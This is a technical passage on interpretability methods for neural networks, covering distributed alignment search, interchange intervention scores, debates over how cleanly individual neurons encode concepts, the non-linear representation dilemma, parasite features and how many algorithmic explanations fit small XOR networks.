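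Nobody knows the right angle in advance for a trained network, and a layer may have thousands of units instead of two. *Distributed alignment search* (DAS), the method that Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced, learns the rotation:

1. Choose an algorithm, a layer of the network, and how many coordinates each variable gets.
2. Start with some rotation of the layer's activations. Each new coordinate is a weighted sum of all the units.
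3. Run the network on a base and a source, and rotate both sets of activations. Copy the variable's coordinates from the source into the base, rotate back, and let the rest of the network run.
4. Make the same swap in the algorithm and compare the two outputs.
5. Adjust the rotation so that the network's output moves toward the algorithm's, and repeat with many pairs of inputs. The network's own weights don't change.
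6. Measure the IIA of the final rotation.

A rotation is one kind of alignment map. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) gives a general form, in which an invertible function splits the activations into one group of coordinates for each variable and a leftover group that doesn't affect the behavior. Researchers first chose the number of coordinates per variable by trial and error. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), which applies the method to the language model Alpaca, replaces this with a mask learned along with the rotation.

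Geiger, Wu and colleagues tried DAS on a network they had trained to compare two pairs of objects. Psychologists use this task to test abstract reasoning in young children and animals, and some had argued that it requires a kind of symbol that neural networks lack. The network solved the task perfectly, and DAS found coordinates for *B*1 and *B*2 with an IIA of 100%. A search through sets of individual units found no such match.

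They also took a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The two sentences were identical except for one word, such as "dog" in the first and "mammal" in the second. DAS again reached 100%, this time for a variable that records whether the first word entails the second. But the coordinates it found split into one part that identifies the first word and another that identifies the second. Copying the identities of both words also copies the relation between them, even if the network hasn't computed that relation yet. The carry in the memory chip that looks up sums raised the same problem.

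Perfect IIA therefore doesn't show that a network has computed a variable by the layer where DAS finds it. The researcher also has to check whether the coordinates split into simpler ones. In the equality network, the coordinates for *B*1 couldn't be separated into representations of the two objects being compared, which is better evidence that the network had computed the comparison.

### Finding a subnetwork first

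*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) classifies DAS as a "what-then-where" method because the researcher proposes an algorithm and then looks for where the network implements it. The automated method by Conmy and colleagues reverses this order. It first isolates a subnetwork, and the researcher then has to work out what that subnetwork computes.

Starting with a subnetwork is better for someone who has no idea what the algorithm is, since DAS can only test algorithms that a person has thought of. A low IIA is also hard to interpret, because the network may use a different algorithm, the variables may be in another layer or need more coordinates, or the search may have found a poor rotation.

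A subnetwork, however, consists of parts that someone chose in advance, usually whole units or groups of them. When two variables share the same units, removing units can't separate them. The rotated AND network fails if we remove either hidden unit, so its smallest working subnetwork is the entire network. Finding that subnetwork doesn't reveal that the network encodes its two inputs along two directions.

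A researcher can also combine the two routes, for example by isolating a subnetwork, guessing from its connections what it does, and then testing the guess with interchange interventions. Klix and colleagues did something similar when they identified the adders in the iPhone's home-button chip.

### Three assumptions about the encoding

Every method for finding variables assumes something about how a network may encode them.

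| Assumption | How to read a variable's value | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One value per unit | from one unit, or from a few units that no other variable uses | the hand-built equality network |
| Linear directions | from one or more weighted sums of the units | the rotated AND network |
| Any nonlinear form | from any invertible function of the whole layer | sequences stored in small recurrent networks |

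Each assumption in the table allows everything the one above it allows, because a rotation by zero degrees leaves the units unchanged and every rotation is an invertible function. A match is therefore easier to find further down the table, but it is weaker evidence about how the network works.

The linear assumption is popular partly because a unit begins by taking a weighted sum of the previous layer, so it can pick out a value along a direction in one step. The assumption also limits how much of the computation a researcher can hide in the encoding. Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025 that without any limit, the algorithm can be matched to almost any network that solves the same task. But the entailment example shows that even with a linear encoding, a researcher can credit the network with a step it hasn't taken.

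Some practical evidence also supports linear encodings. Geiger and colleagues (2025) cite a study in which Huang and colleagues used only linear maps to locate a model's variables for tasks such as judging whether a price lies between two limits. These variables helped predict whether the model would still answer correctly when the task changed, for instance when the price was given in Turkish lira. A reading that predicts behavior in new conditions is more useful than one fitted only to the inputs used to find it.

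Some networks encode their variables nonlinearly. Csordás and colleagues trained small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, to repeat sequences of symbols. The networks represented each symbol by a direction, and the symbol's position by the size of the activation along that direction. For example, an A in position 1 might add 1 along the direction for A, and an A in position 2 might add 0.1.

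| Where A appears | Activation along A's direction |
| --- | --- |
| nowhere | 0 |
| position 2 only | 0.1 |
| position 1 only | 1 |
| both positions | 1.1 |

The symbol A is in position 2 when the activation is 0.1 or 1.1, but not when it is 0 or 1, so no single cut-off separates the two cases. Swapping the activation along this direction would also change both positions. A linear search for "the symbol in position 2" would fail, although the network stores that information.

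Sometimes an encoding is hard to read because researchers are looking for the wrong variables. A language model trained on records of the board game Othello seemed at first to represent the board nonlinearly. Neel Nanda and colleagues later found that they could read the board linearly if they looked for whether each piece belonged to the player about to move, instead of whether it was black or white. A piece's color is the XOR of whether it belongs to that player and whose turn it is, and a weighted sum can't compute an XOR.

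As of 2025, Geiger and colleagues knew of no variable that a large pretrained language model encodes nonlinearly, though some features need more than one direction. For example, models arrange the days of the week in a ring. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) argues that researchers still shouldn't rely on the assumption that encodings are linear. Hewitt experimented with *steering vectors*, lists of numbers added to a model's activations to change its behavior. One vector steered a language model toward four different tasks when added at four different strengths. In a second experiment, two vectors each steered the model toward a different task, but their sum steered it toward a third, unrelated task.

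Hewitt trained these vectors to behave this way, and a model might never produce such activations by itself. Hewitt anticipates this objection and fairly replies that nobody has a principled account of which vectors are natural. The experiments show that later layers can respond to one direction in very nonlinear ways, but they don't show that a model stores any of its own variables like this. For DAS, this means a successful swap shows how the network responds to the activations we tested, and other strengths or combinations need their own tests.

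### How much does a single unit carry?

Most large language models are *transformers*, whose layers pass information along by reading and adding to a long list of numbers called the *residual stream*. Some layers contain the kind of units described so far, usually called neurons. Each neuron adds a fixed vector, multiplied by the neuron's activation, to the stream.

For several years, most researchers thought that individual neurons mixed unrelated concepts. The leading explanation was *superposition*, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons represents them as nearly perpendicular directions, so that each neuron helps represent many concepts. Researchers therefore trained extra models to separate the activations into individual concepts before trying to interpret them.

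In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this was mostly a mistake. The essay, which Cammarata calls a working hypothesis, treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate *poles*. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, using older tools on an older model.

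Cammarata attributes most cases where a neuron seems to mix unrelated jobs to gradual growth. One neuron began by detecting "iy", then came to detect "diy" and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think its jobs were unrelated. In an older image-recognition network, almost no neurons in the last layer were interpretable. After architectural improvements, with the same network size and training data, 99–100% of them were.

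As Cammarata acknowledges, the 90% figure depends on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation must be before we ignore it. In a companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested the claim in ways that depend less on such judgments. They wrote short descriptions of neurons and used them to predict behavior. Given a neuron's description, a judge model was 95% accurate at telling passages in which the neuron fired from random text. Some neurons had several unrelated roles, but most had one role that mattered far more than any other.

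*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic, examines what neurons add to the residual stream instead of what makes them fire. In about 1% or fewer of the cases sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in a Llama model fires for questions about the password cracker John the Ripper and about the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron makes the model more likely to write "John". For tracing an algorithm, a neuron's output is a better guide than its inputs, because later layers receive the output.

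A value can be spread across many neurons even when each neuron is readable. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong, but most of those neurons represented concepts related to the fact. Spreading is more extreme when two wires encode a bit by whether they agree, because neither wire alone gives any information about the bit. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, the same researchers used single neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than a keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labeled examples, which suggests that one neuron often holds only part of the relevant information.

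The number of neurons that work together also matters. Tigges and colleagues studied a *mixture-of-experts* model, which sends each token (a word or part of a word) to a few selected groups of neurons. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of activations in those groups, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) applied the same limit on error to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000 because the largest model has many more neurons.

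This doesn't contradict Cammarata's estimate, which inneratom-ai has yet to test. Every neuron could have a clear function even if each prediction depended on hundreds of thousands of them. Someone looking for an algorithm could then understand the individual parts, like an engineer who has recognized the gates in a netlist, but would still have to work out which neurons together encode a variable.

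The stream may be encoded differently from the neurons. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (2026), Linda Linsefors argues that models compress many features into the stream, where there is much more need for it, but not into the neurons. She argues that superposition everywhere would create too much interference, and that correcting the errors would probably take more resources than superposition saved. If Linsefors is right, the first assumption in the table could be a good approximation for neurons, while a search of the stream would still need to look for directions. These are compatible because each neuron writes to the stream along a fixed direction.

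### Testing the scores on known systems

A score such as IIA is hard to judge on a trained network because nobody knows the true algorithm. Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, tested more than thirty scores on ten simulated systems with accepted explanations. The systems included a transformer compiled from a known program, a logic circuit, a transistor circuit, a gas and the MOS 6502, the microprocessor that Jonas and Kording had studied. For each system, the researchers wrote down the correct high-level description and its mapping, and then made incorrect versions. A good score should separate the correct version from the incorrect ones.

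Scores didn't do this reliably when they were based on matching outputs, on responses to changed inputs, or on whether variables could be read from the system's states. Scores based on interventions did much better, but they weren't equally good. IIA detected the planted error in only two of six further experiments.

IIA checks only the final output, so it can miss errors in earlier steps. It also doesn't test the parts of the network that an explanation leaves out. Suppose a network has an extra unit that reverses the answer whenever it is on, but the unit is off for every input in the test. Every swap gives the expected result, and IIA is 100%. The error appears only if we force the extra unit on.

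Méloux and colleagues propose a score called the *causal abstraction error* (CAE). To compute it, they set one or more of the algorithm's variables to random values, put the system into a matching physical state and compare the results. They also disturb the parts of the system that the explanation treats as irrelevant. CAE detected all six planted errors. Without the disturbances, it missed two, including one that involved a hidden common cause.

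Someone still has to decide which parts to disturb. The answer passes through the second hidden layer of the hand-built equality network, but that layer has no counterpart in the algorithm, so scrambling it would make a correct explanation look wrong. Méloux and colleagues avoid this by declaring such parts "internal" and leaving them alone. That leaves parts to disturb in only two of the benchmark's ten systems, the logic circuit and a gene network, so the benchmark tests this feature of CAE only on those two.

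For most systems, about 30 interventions were enough to expose an incorrect explanation, but rare errors took more. In the compiled transformer, which ranks the items in a sequence, the researchers planted an error that appeared only when the first item was the smallest. In a sequence of 15 items this happens one time in 15, and the number of interventions needed grew in proportion to the sequence's length. The size of the transformer made little difference. Exposing an explanation that fails on one input in a million would therefore take millions of random interventions, unless someone had an idea of where to look.

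In all these tests the researchers supplied the mapping, so they were checking whether they could recognize a correct explanation by its score, which is easier than finding one. Méloux and colleagues also warn that CAE doesn't stop researchers from making a mapping complicated enough to pass. Their benchmark limits this by allowing each low-level part to belong to only one high-level variable, but the original units of the rotated AND network can't satisfy that rule. To use CAE on such a network, a researcher must first choose new coordinates, and CAE doesn't specify which choices are allowed.

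## Can any neural network be matched to any algorithm?

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the alignment map can be any invertible function, every algorithm for a task matches almost every network that performs the task. A match found this way is therefore uninformative. A researcher might still reasonably try a more flexible map when a rotation fails to find a variable, because some networks encode variables nonlinearly.

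### Five assumptions

The theorem is about interchange interventions on the new coordinates that the map creates. The algorithm matches if its answer agrees with the network's after every such swap, including several swaps at once. The proof assumes that:

1. Someone could list the possible inputs one after another, even if the list never ends. This is true of texts and digital images, but not of inputs that can be any real number.
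2. Different inputs produce different activations in every layer, so no layer loses information about the input. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random weights have this property with probability 1, if we ignore rounding.
3. In every layer, and for every possible answer, some setting of the activations makes the rest of the network give that answer. Language models can fail this in theory, but they seldom seem to in practice.
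4. The network is big enough. Each of the algorithm's variables needs a coordinate of its own, in the right order from layer to layer, and every layer needs at least one coordinate to spare.
5. The network already gives the right answer for every input.

### Why the proof works

The task of comparing two pairs of bits has sixteen inputs. We can number them from 0 to 15 by reading the four bits as a binary number, so 1, 0, 1, 1 is number 11. Suppose a trained network performs the task and its activations are different for each input.

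The map gives each of the sixteen activation patterns two new coordinates, and both hold the number of the input. We assign the variable *B*1, which records whether *x*1 equals *x*2, to the first coordinate. To read *B*1, we look up the input with that number and compare its *x*1 and *x*2 by hand.

A swap copies the first coordinate from the source and keeps the second from the base. The result is a pair of different numbers, such as 1 and 11, which no input produces. The network's ordinary behavior therefore doesn't determine which activations this pair should stand for, so we pick activations from which the rest of the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts.

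The third assumption guarantees that such activations exist. The later layers are continuous, so a small enough change to the activations doesn't affect the answer. This leaves plenty of activations to choose from, so each of the 240 mixed pairs can have its own, which keeps the map invertible. This still works for an infinite list of inputs, because there are more available activations than items in any list. If the base and source are the same input, the map returns the original activations, and the network is right by the fifth assumption. The full proof repeats this construction layer by layer.

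The same numbering also works for a rival algorithm. Let *C*1 record whether *x*1 equals *x*3, let *C*2 record whether *x*2 equals *x*4, and output 1 if *C*1 and *C*2 agree. This algorithm computes the same function as the original, since both output 1 exactly when the number of 1s in the input is even, but the same swap can change their outputs differently.

| | First coordinate | Second coordinate | Answer needed for *B*1 | Answer needed for *C*1 |
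| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base 1, 0, 1, 1 | 11 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Source 0, 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Base with first coordinate from source | 1 | 11 | 1 | 0 |

We can match the same network to either algorithm by changing only the map. We send the pair 1, 11 to activations that give the answer 1 to match the original algorithm, or to activations that give 0 to match the rival.

The assumption that no layer loses information is essential, because a network that discards information can't be matched to algorithms that need it. The hand-built network for this task doesn't satisfy the assumption. Its first hidden layer is all zeros for both 0, 0, 0, 0 and 0, 0, 1, 1, but *C*1 is 1 for one of these inputs and 0 for the other, so no map can recover *C*1 from that layer or any later one.

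### The comparison with Putnam

Putnam's argument also starts from the premise that the rock is never in the same state twice, just as the network never has the same activations for two different inputs. In both cases, an observer works out what the algorithm would do and then labels the physical states to fit, so the encoding contains the whole computation. Each coordinate in the proof acts like the input memory that Chalmers added to the lazy prime tester.

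But Putnam's reading covers only the states the rock actually passed through, whereas the map in the theorem covers every input and every swap. Geiger and colleagues therefore call the result a stronger triviality argument than the earlier ones.

Chalmers requires each variable to have a separate region. Each variable has one in the new coordinates, so the requirement excludes the map only if we apply it to the original units. But then it also excludes ordinary rotations.

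Anyone who had the map could also use it to intervene on the network. They could set *B*1 without disturbing the other variables, convert back to activations, and get the output that the algorithm predicts. Geiger and colleagues note that if a causal explanation only has to give the effects of interventions, we have no grounds for rejecting this one.

The theorem is weaker than the claim about rocks in that it applies only to networks that already compute the right function. It is closer to Putnam's other claim, that any system with the right input-output behavior runs every automaton with that behavior.

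### Maps that a computer can learn

A proof that a map exists doesn't mean anyone can find it, so Sutter and colleagues trained three kinds of map on real networks. The simplest assigned whole units to variables. The second kind were linear maps, like the rotations in distributed alignment search. The most flexible were reversible neural networks, which can compute complicated nonlinear functions and can also be run backwards.

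The first experiments used small networks that compare two pairs of objects, each a list of four numbers. The networks had three hidden layers of 16 units and were over 99% accurate. With linear maps, interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) for the two equality variables fell sharply in the third layer, which suggests that the variables are in the earlier layers. With nonlinear maps, IIA was nearly perfect in every layer, so it no longer indicated where the variables were. The most flexible map reached over 80% IIA even on untrained networks with random weights.

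None of the maps worked for one algorithm, which copies the first object into a variable and does all the comparing in a single later step. Its IIA stayed near 50%, about chance. By the theorem, a perfect map should exist if the assumptions hold, so Sutter and colleagues looked for the reason they hadn't found one. They checked 1,280,000 inputs and found no two with the same activations, so the information about the first object was probably still there. Their nonlinear map could fit a set of 1,000 examples with over 99% IIA, but its IIA on the full training set stayed below about 55%.

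They concluded that the map lacked the capacity for such a complicated function. The network had pushed together inputs that agreed on both equalities. In the original inputs, the closest agreeing pair was about twice as close as the closest disagreeing pair. In the third layer, the closest agreeing pair was about 45 times as close as the closest disagreeing pair. A map has to pull these nearly identical points apart again to recover the first object.

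Geiger and colleagues cite this paper as showing that reversible networks couldn't learn the required maps, but that is true only of the first-object algorithm.

### Language models that can't do the task

The next task was to complete a sentence with the right name. After "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", the right answer is "Juana". The proposed algorithm records in a single variable whether the giver was mentioned first or second, then outputs the other name.

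Sutter and colleagues tested this algorithm on four language models from the Pythia family, with 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters (adjustable numbers such as weights). Only the two larger models learned the task, but the nonlinear maps reached perfect IIA on all four while the models' weights were still random. The maps also matched the algorithm to the trained 31M and 70M models, though imperfectly. Sutter and colleagues suggest that late in training, the activations of these small models bunch together in a few directions, which makes information harder to extract.

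The theorem doesn't cover these cases, since a network with random weights doesn't solve the task. But the proof suggests why the maps could succeed anyway. The network's own answers matter only when a swap leaves its state unchanged. Most swaps create a state that no input produces, and a flexible map can send that state to activations that give the right answer. The map is itself a neural network, trained here on a million examples, so it can learn to solve the task even though the language model can't.

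Training the language model changed how complicated the map had to be. The 410M model began to succeed at the task after about 3,000 training steps.

| Map | IIA on the 410M model during training |
| --- | --- |
| Nonlinear, 8 layers | nearly perfect throughout, even with random weights |
| Nonlinear, 4 layers | high, with a dip at step 1,000 |
| Nonlinear, 1 or 2 layers | perfect only later in training |
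| Linear | rises roughly with the model's own accuracy, nearly perfect at the end |

Sutter and colleagues have the intuition that the linear map shows what the model has learned, but they say they can't justify this formally. The linear map may have learned some of the task itself, since its IIA was sometimes higher than the model's accuracy.

A further experiment used networks whose algorithm was known. The input was three pairs of objects, and the answer was yes if the middle pair matched and at least one outer pair matched. One algorithm checks, for each outer pair, whether both it and the middle pair match, and answers yes if either check succeeds. Another checks whether at least one outer pair matches, and combines this with the result for the middle pair. For each algorithm, Sutter and colleagues trained a network to store that algorithm's variables in its second hidden layer.

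With linear maps, each network's own algorithm scored almost 100%, while the rival scored about 75% in one network and 65% in the other. With nonlinear maps, the rival scored almost as well as the network's own algorithm in one network and equally well in the other. This is the clearest evidence that a flexible map can make a false reading look as good as a true one. It is weaker evidence about whether linear maps are the right choice in general, because training had put each variable into whole units, where a linear map can easily find it.

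Sutter and colleagues call the resulting problem the *non-linear representation dilemma*. If we allow only linear maps, we may miss variables that a network encodes nonlinearly, but allowing nonlinear maps may lead us to attribute variables to the network that it doesn't have.

### Parasite features

Linear maps can also appear to find variables that a network doesn't have. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes how a map can join two unrelated directions in a network's activations. One direction detects some property of the input, and the other steers the output. Together they look like a single variable that carries information from input to output.

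Their example is an ordinary English language model that writes "is" after a singular subject and "are" after a plural one. A direction somewhere in the model controls the number of the verb. They then add a neuron that records the gender of the subject but has no outgoing connections. This neuron can't affect anything, so the model behaves exactly as before.

Suppose the gender neuron has activation *g* = −1 for a man and 1 for a woman. Let *n* be the activation along the number direction. The model writes "are" if *n* is positive and "is" if *n* is negative, and for singular subjects *n* is −0.5. A linear map can replace *g* and *n* with two new coordinates,

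*p* = *g* + *n*, *q* = *n* − *g*.

We convert back with *g* = (*p* − *q*)/2 and *n* = (*p* + *q*)/2. Now we swap *p* between two sentences and keep *q* fixed.

| Sentence | *g* | *n* | *p* | *q* | Verb |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The man next to the counter | −1 | −0.5 | −1.5 | 0.5 | is |
| The woman next to the counter | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −1.5 | is |
| Man, with *p* from the woman | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | are |
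| Woman, with *p* from the man | 0 | −1.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 | is |

Both swaps fit the absurd rule that men take singular verbs and women take plural ones. The connection between gender and number exists only in the map, where the coordinate *p* picks up the gender difference from *g*. Converting back moves half of that difference into *n*, where the model can use it.

The swap raises *n* by 1, so it would fail if *n* were −2 for singular subjects. A map that first multiplies *g* by 3 would raise *n* by 3 and succeed. Sutter and colleagues prove that an invertible linear map can make the swap succeed whenever the detecting direction separates the two groups of inputs clearly enough and each group is compact. If a group weren't compact, the stretching would change the output for swaps within it. They prove a similar result, under stricter conditions, for rotations, which can't stretch anything.

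### Gender, verbs and carried digits

Real models have many directions that detect one thing and many that steer another, even without neurons added for a demonstration. Sutter and colleagues looked for parasite features in two models. Their map rotated the coordinates and then applied a general linear transformation to just two of the new ones, so it was only slightly more flexible than a rotation.

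One experiment tested whether the gender of a singular subject could be made to control the number of the verb in Pythia-1B. With the new map, it did so strongly in many layers, including on test sentences not used to train the map. Rotations had a weaker and less consistent effect. Nobody would seriously propose this rule, and an ordinary run refutes it, since the model writes "is" after "The woman next to the counter".

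The addition task is more worrying because the proposed algorithm is plausible. Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers with over 99% accuracy, and researchers had suggested that it uses a variable for the carried 1. There is a carry in 27 + 64 = 91, because the ones digits add to 11, but none in 18 + 11 = 29. If the model uses this variable, copying its value from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 91 to 81.

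Rotations had failed to find such a variable, but the slightly more flexible map found one. Sutter and colleagues then moved the model's state to points across the plane of the map's two special coordinates. Sums with a carry were separated from sums without one along one diagonal, and moving along the other changed the answer by 10. The unaltered sums all lay in a middle region where the answer stayed the same. When the researchers used the same kind of map for genuine subject-verb agreement, singular subjects were already in the region that produces singular verbs, and plural subjects were in the region that produces plural verbs.

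They also removed both coordinates. Accuracy fell from 99.1% to 98.8%, whereas removing random pairs of coordinates left it at 99.12% on average. The model therefore adds almost as well without the supposed carry variable, although models can sometimes compensate for a missing part.

This is good evidence that the map had joined two separate directions, but the model could still have a carry variable in a nonlinear form. The conclusion also depends on the two directions being causally independent, and Sutter and colleagues have no general definition of that. They offer two conditions, either of which they think is usually sufficient: the directions concern unrelated features of the data, or moving along one doesn't affect how the model responds to the other. The first condition is easy to accept for gender and number, but harder to apply to a sum and its carry.

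### The dispute over illusory subspaces

Researchers had argued about a similar case before. As *Parasite Features* recounts it, Makelov and colleagues warned in 2024 of "interpretability illusions", in which a swap combines a direction that detects a property but has no effect on the output with a *dormant* direction. The dormant direction doesn't vary between inputs, but it changes the output if someone forces it to. Makelov and colleagues considered such a swap unfaithful to the model because it relies on activity that the model ignores. Wu and colleagues replied that relying on ignored activity isn't necessarily a fault. (Atticus Geiger was a co-author on both sides.)

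A small example supports the reply to some extent. Suppose a network stores a variable in one unit, *h*1, and the next layer responds only to the sum *h*1 + *h*2. Raising *h*1 and lowering *h*2 by the same amount then has no effect on the next layer. Raising *h*1 alone combines a change of this kind with a change in the sum. A swap of *h*1 is still genuine, because *h*1 is where the network stores the variable, even though half of the swap has no effect.

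We can tell this case from an illusion by watching ordinary runs. Here, the part that affects the output, *h*1 + *h*2, changes when the stored variable changes. In an illusion, that part stays the same until someone intervenes.

Parasite features are a broader category because the detecting direction may be used elsewhere in the model and the steering direction may be active in ordinary runs. The two directions can also concern different concepts. Wu and colleagues' reply is convincing when both parts of a swap belong to one variable, but it is hard to see how it could justify a variable that detects gender but steers number.

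### Limiting the map

The most direct reply to the theorem is to allow only linear maps. The proof then fails, because a linear map can't send every mixed pair to a separately chosen destination. In the experiments with known algorithms, linear maps also fit the right algorithm better than the wrong ones. Sutter and colleagues (2025) recommend this limit when there is reason to believe that the network encodes the variables linearly. A successful linear search isn't enough to justify that belief, because the search already assumes linear encoding. The limit is also too loose to exclude parasite features, and allowing only rotations would make them rarer without eliminating them.

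Geiger and colleagues doubt that one limit will suit every case, because they expect the appropriate maps to differ between brains and artificial networks, and between tasks. They also point out that any limit needs a justification beyond successful interventions, perhaps from a theory of which groupings are natural or of what the network's states represent. Philosophers have proposed both kinds of theory for chips and brains but haven't agreed on either.

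### Charging for complexity

We could instead allow any map but prefer simple ones, as Millhouse proposed for physical systems. The results for the 410M model support this to some extent. The map needed eight layers to get nearly perfect results throughout training, but one or two were enough once the model had learned the task and did more of the computation itself.

Researchers have faced the same problem with *probes*, small models trained to predict some property from a network's activations. A powerful probe can learn to compute the property itself, even if the network never uses it. Proposed remedies include testing how much a probe can memorize, measuring its accuracy at each level of complexity, and counting the bits needed to describe it. Sutter and colleagues (2025) say that researchers never agreed on a solution. Nobody knows how much extra accuracy should justify an extra layer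 in an alignment map, either.

Even with an agreed penalty for complex maps, parasite features would incur only a small one. The map used to find the carry needed only a two-coordinate transformation on top of a rotation, so any penalty large enough to exclude it would probably exclude some genuine variables as well.

### Testing the map on new inputs

Geiger and colleagues treat the theorem as they treated the recoded two-wire circuit. They accept that the network implements each matching algorithm, but not that every match is a good explanation. We usually want an explanation to cover inputs we haven't tried, and often to predict what the network will do after further training.

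Their example is a child who can tell whether two shapes and two faces show the same relation. If the child has a variable for "these two are the same" and can tell an up arrow from a down arrow, the child should also manage the task with arrows in place of faces. If the child fails, any such variable is specific to faces. Likewise, a map that reveals how a network works should still succeed when the inputs change in ways that don't matter to the algorithm.

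Sutter and colleagues (2025) tried this with the name task. In their main experiment, the test sentences were new but could contain names from the training sentences. When they tested with entirely different names, the nonlinear map failed on the 410M model with random weights. On the trained model, it still achieved perfect IIA, and a linear map did reasonably well. Testing with new names therefore ruled out a false match that had passed on IIA alone, without requiring the map to be linear.

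However, testing a map on new inputs evaluates how we found the map more than the map itself. The theorem guarantees a perfect map for *all* the inputs on the list, including every new name, so a researcher who had that map would pass any test with new inputs. The test works because training on a limited sample rarely produces such a map. It therefore depends, like the penalty for complexity, on learning methods that favor simple solutions. In support of the test, Geiger and colleagues argue that humans and neural networks both seem to learn compact solutions, so a compact algorithm is more likely to predict what they do next.

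Testing on new inputs is also less useful against parasite features. The map from gender to number worked on held-out test sentences, and it would probably work for new nouns because the model detects gender in those too. It is better to check whether the model follows the rule in ordinary runs, and whether the inputs already lie where the supposed variable would put them.

Sutter and colleagues ran the new-names test on only one algorithm. They didn't repeat it for the networks with three pairs of objects, where nonlinear maps matched both the true algorithm and its rival. A test with new inputs might distinguish the two algorithms, or both maps might pass.

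## How many explanations fit one network?

Sutter and colleagues were able to match one network to rival algorithms because their maps could recombine its activations. If a map can't do this, each of the algorithm's variables has to occupy whole units, and there are a finite number of ways to choose those units. In a small enough network, a computer can try every choice and count how many fit the algorithm.

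In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues counted the explanations that fit networks computing simple logic functions. They wanted to count only competing explanations, so they fixed both the behavior to explain and the standard an explanation has to meet. Two explanations are then *incompatible* if they give different algorithms, or if they place the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

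### Every explanation of a small XOR network

Their first network has two inputs, two hidden layers of three units and one output, and they trained it to compute XOR. In one search, they first removed every possible combination of units and connections and ran each remaining subnetwork on its own. Of these subnetworks, 85 still computed XOR perfectly. They then went through each of the 85 layer by layer, looking for a cut-off that would turn a unit's activations into the output of a logic gate. Several gates often fitted the same unit, so they followed up every combination. The subnetworks had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, or more than 45,000 in total.

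In another search, the researchers started with algorithms and looked for units in the network that could carry their intermediate values. There are 56 ways to build XOR from AND, OR and NOT using formulas of limited depth, but the researchers tested only two candidate algorithms on this network. They found 159 mappings with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%, including some for each algorithm.

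The researchers always let higher activations stand for 1, so swapping 0 and 1, as in Pruss's inverted adder, doesn't explain the number of interpretations. They also required each gate to occupy a single unit, which left out distributed encodings. But they didn't require the 85 subnetworks to be minimal, so some may be copies of others with useless connections added.

### Where 24 interpretations come from

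An appendix lists all 24 interpretations of one subnetwork from another XOR network, and sorting them shows why there are so many. The subnetwork's first hidden layer has two units, and each unit's activation falls into one of three ranges, depending on how many inputs are 1. This is one of the two units.

| Inputs | Activation | 1 if above −0.003 | 1 if above 0.321 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0, 0 | above 0.321 | 1 | 1 |
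| 0, 1 or 1, 0 | between the cut-offs | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | below −0.003 | 0 | 0 |
| Gate | | NAND | NOR |

Moving the cut-off turns the unit from NAND into NOR, just as moving a boundary turned Shagrir's three-range gate from AND into OR. The other unit works the same way. The rest of the network has to distinguish unequal inputs from equal ones, so one unit must be NAND and the other NOR, but either can be the NAND. With two ways to assign these roles and three combinations of cut-offs that work in the next layer, there are six interpretations.

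Each of the six appears four times, because some gates differ only on combinations of values that never occur. For example, one unit in the second hidden layer could be the NOR of the two earlier units, or the NOT of the NAND unit. These gates disagree only when the NAND unit is 0 and the NOR unit is 1. No input produces that state, since NOR is 1 only when both inputs are 0, and NAND is then 1 too.

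This fourfold repetition is a weakness in the test. Chalmers's condition also covers states that never arise, so we could force the two units into the missing state and see what the later unit does. At most six of the 24 interpretations would survive, and those are harder to dismiss. We could treat the units as three-valued instead, but then the network isn't running an algorithm made of two-valued gates.

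Four of the 56 formulas fit the same network, with twelve mappings in total. Two of the four use the same pair of units, labeled NAND and OR in one formula and AND and NOR in the other. These labels differ by a swap of 0 and 1, so the count of mappings seems to include some relabelings that the count of interpretations leaves out.

### Wider layers and more tasks

Méloux and colleagues then trained many networks with hidden layers of different widths. As the layers widened from two units to five, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one mapping, and none had exactly one interpretation. (The medians leave out networks with no valid explanation. The interpretation counts are also too low, because the researchers skipped subnetworks that kept most of the network.)

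With three units per hidden layer, both counts fell as the number of logic gates the network learned at once increased to four, with no clear change beyond that. The researchers had expected a decrease because a network that learns more tasks has less spare capacity. The decrease suggests that some of the multiplicity is real redundancy in the network.

Other changes to training helped less. Adding noise to the inputs cut the average number of working subnetworks from 52.3 to 28.6, but each then had about seven times as many interpretations. Untrained random networks that happened to compute a logic gate also had multiple explanations.

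The largest network in the study distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s. The researchers separated its last few layers, which have three units each, and found 3,209 subnetworks that reproduced those layers' output. Joining any of these to all the earlier layers gives a working subnetwork of the full network, so the full network has at least 3,209, though many may be near-copies of each other.

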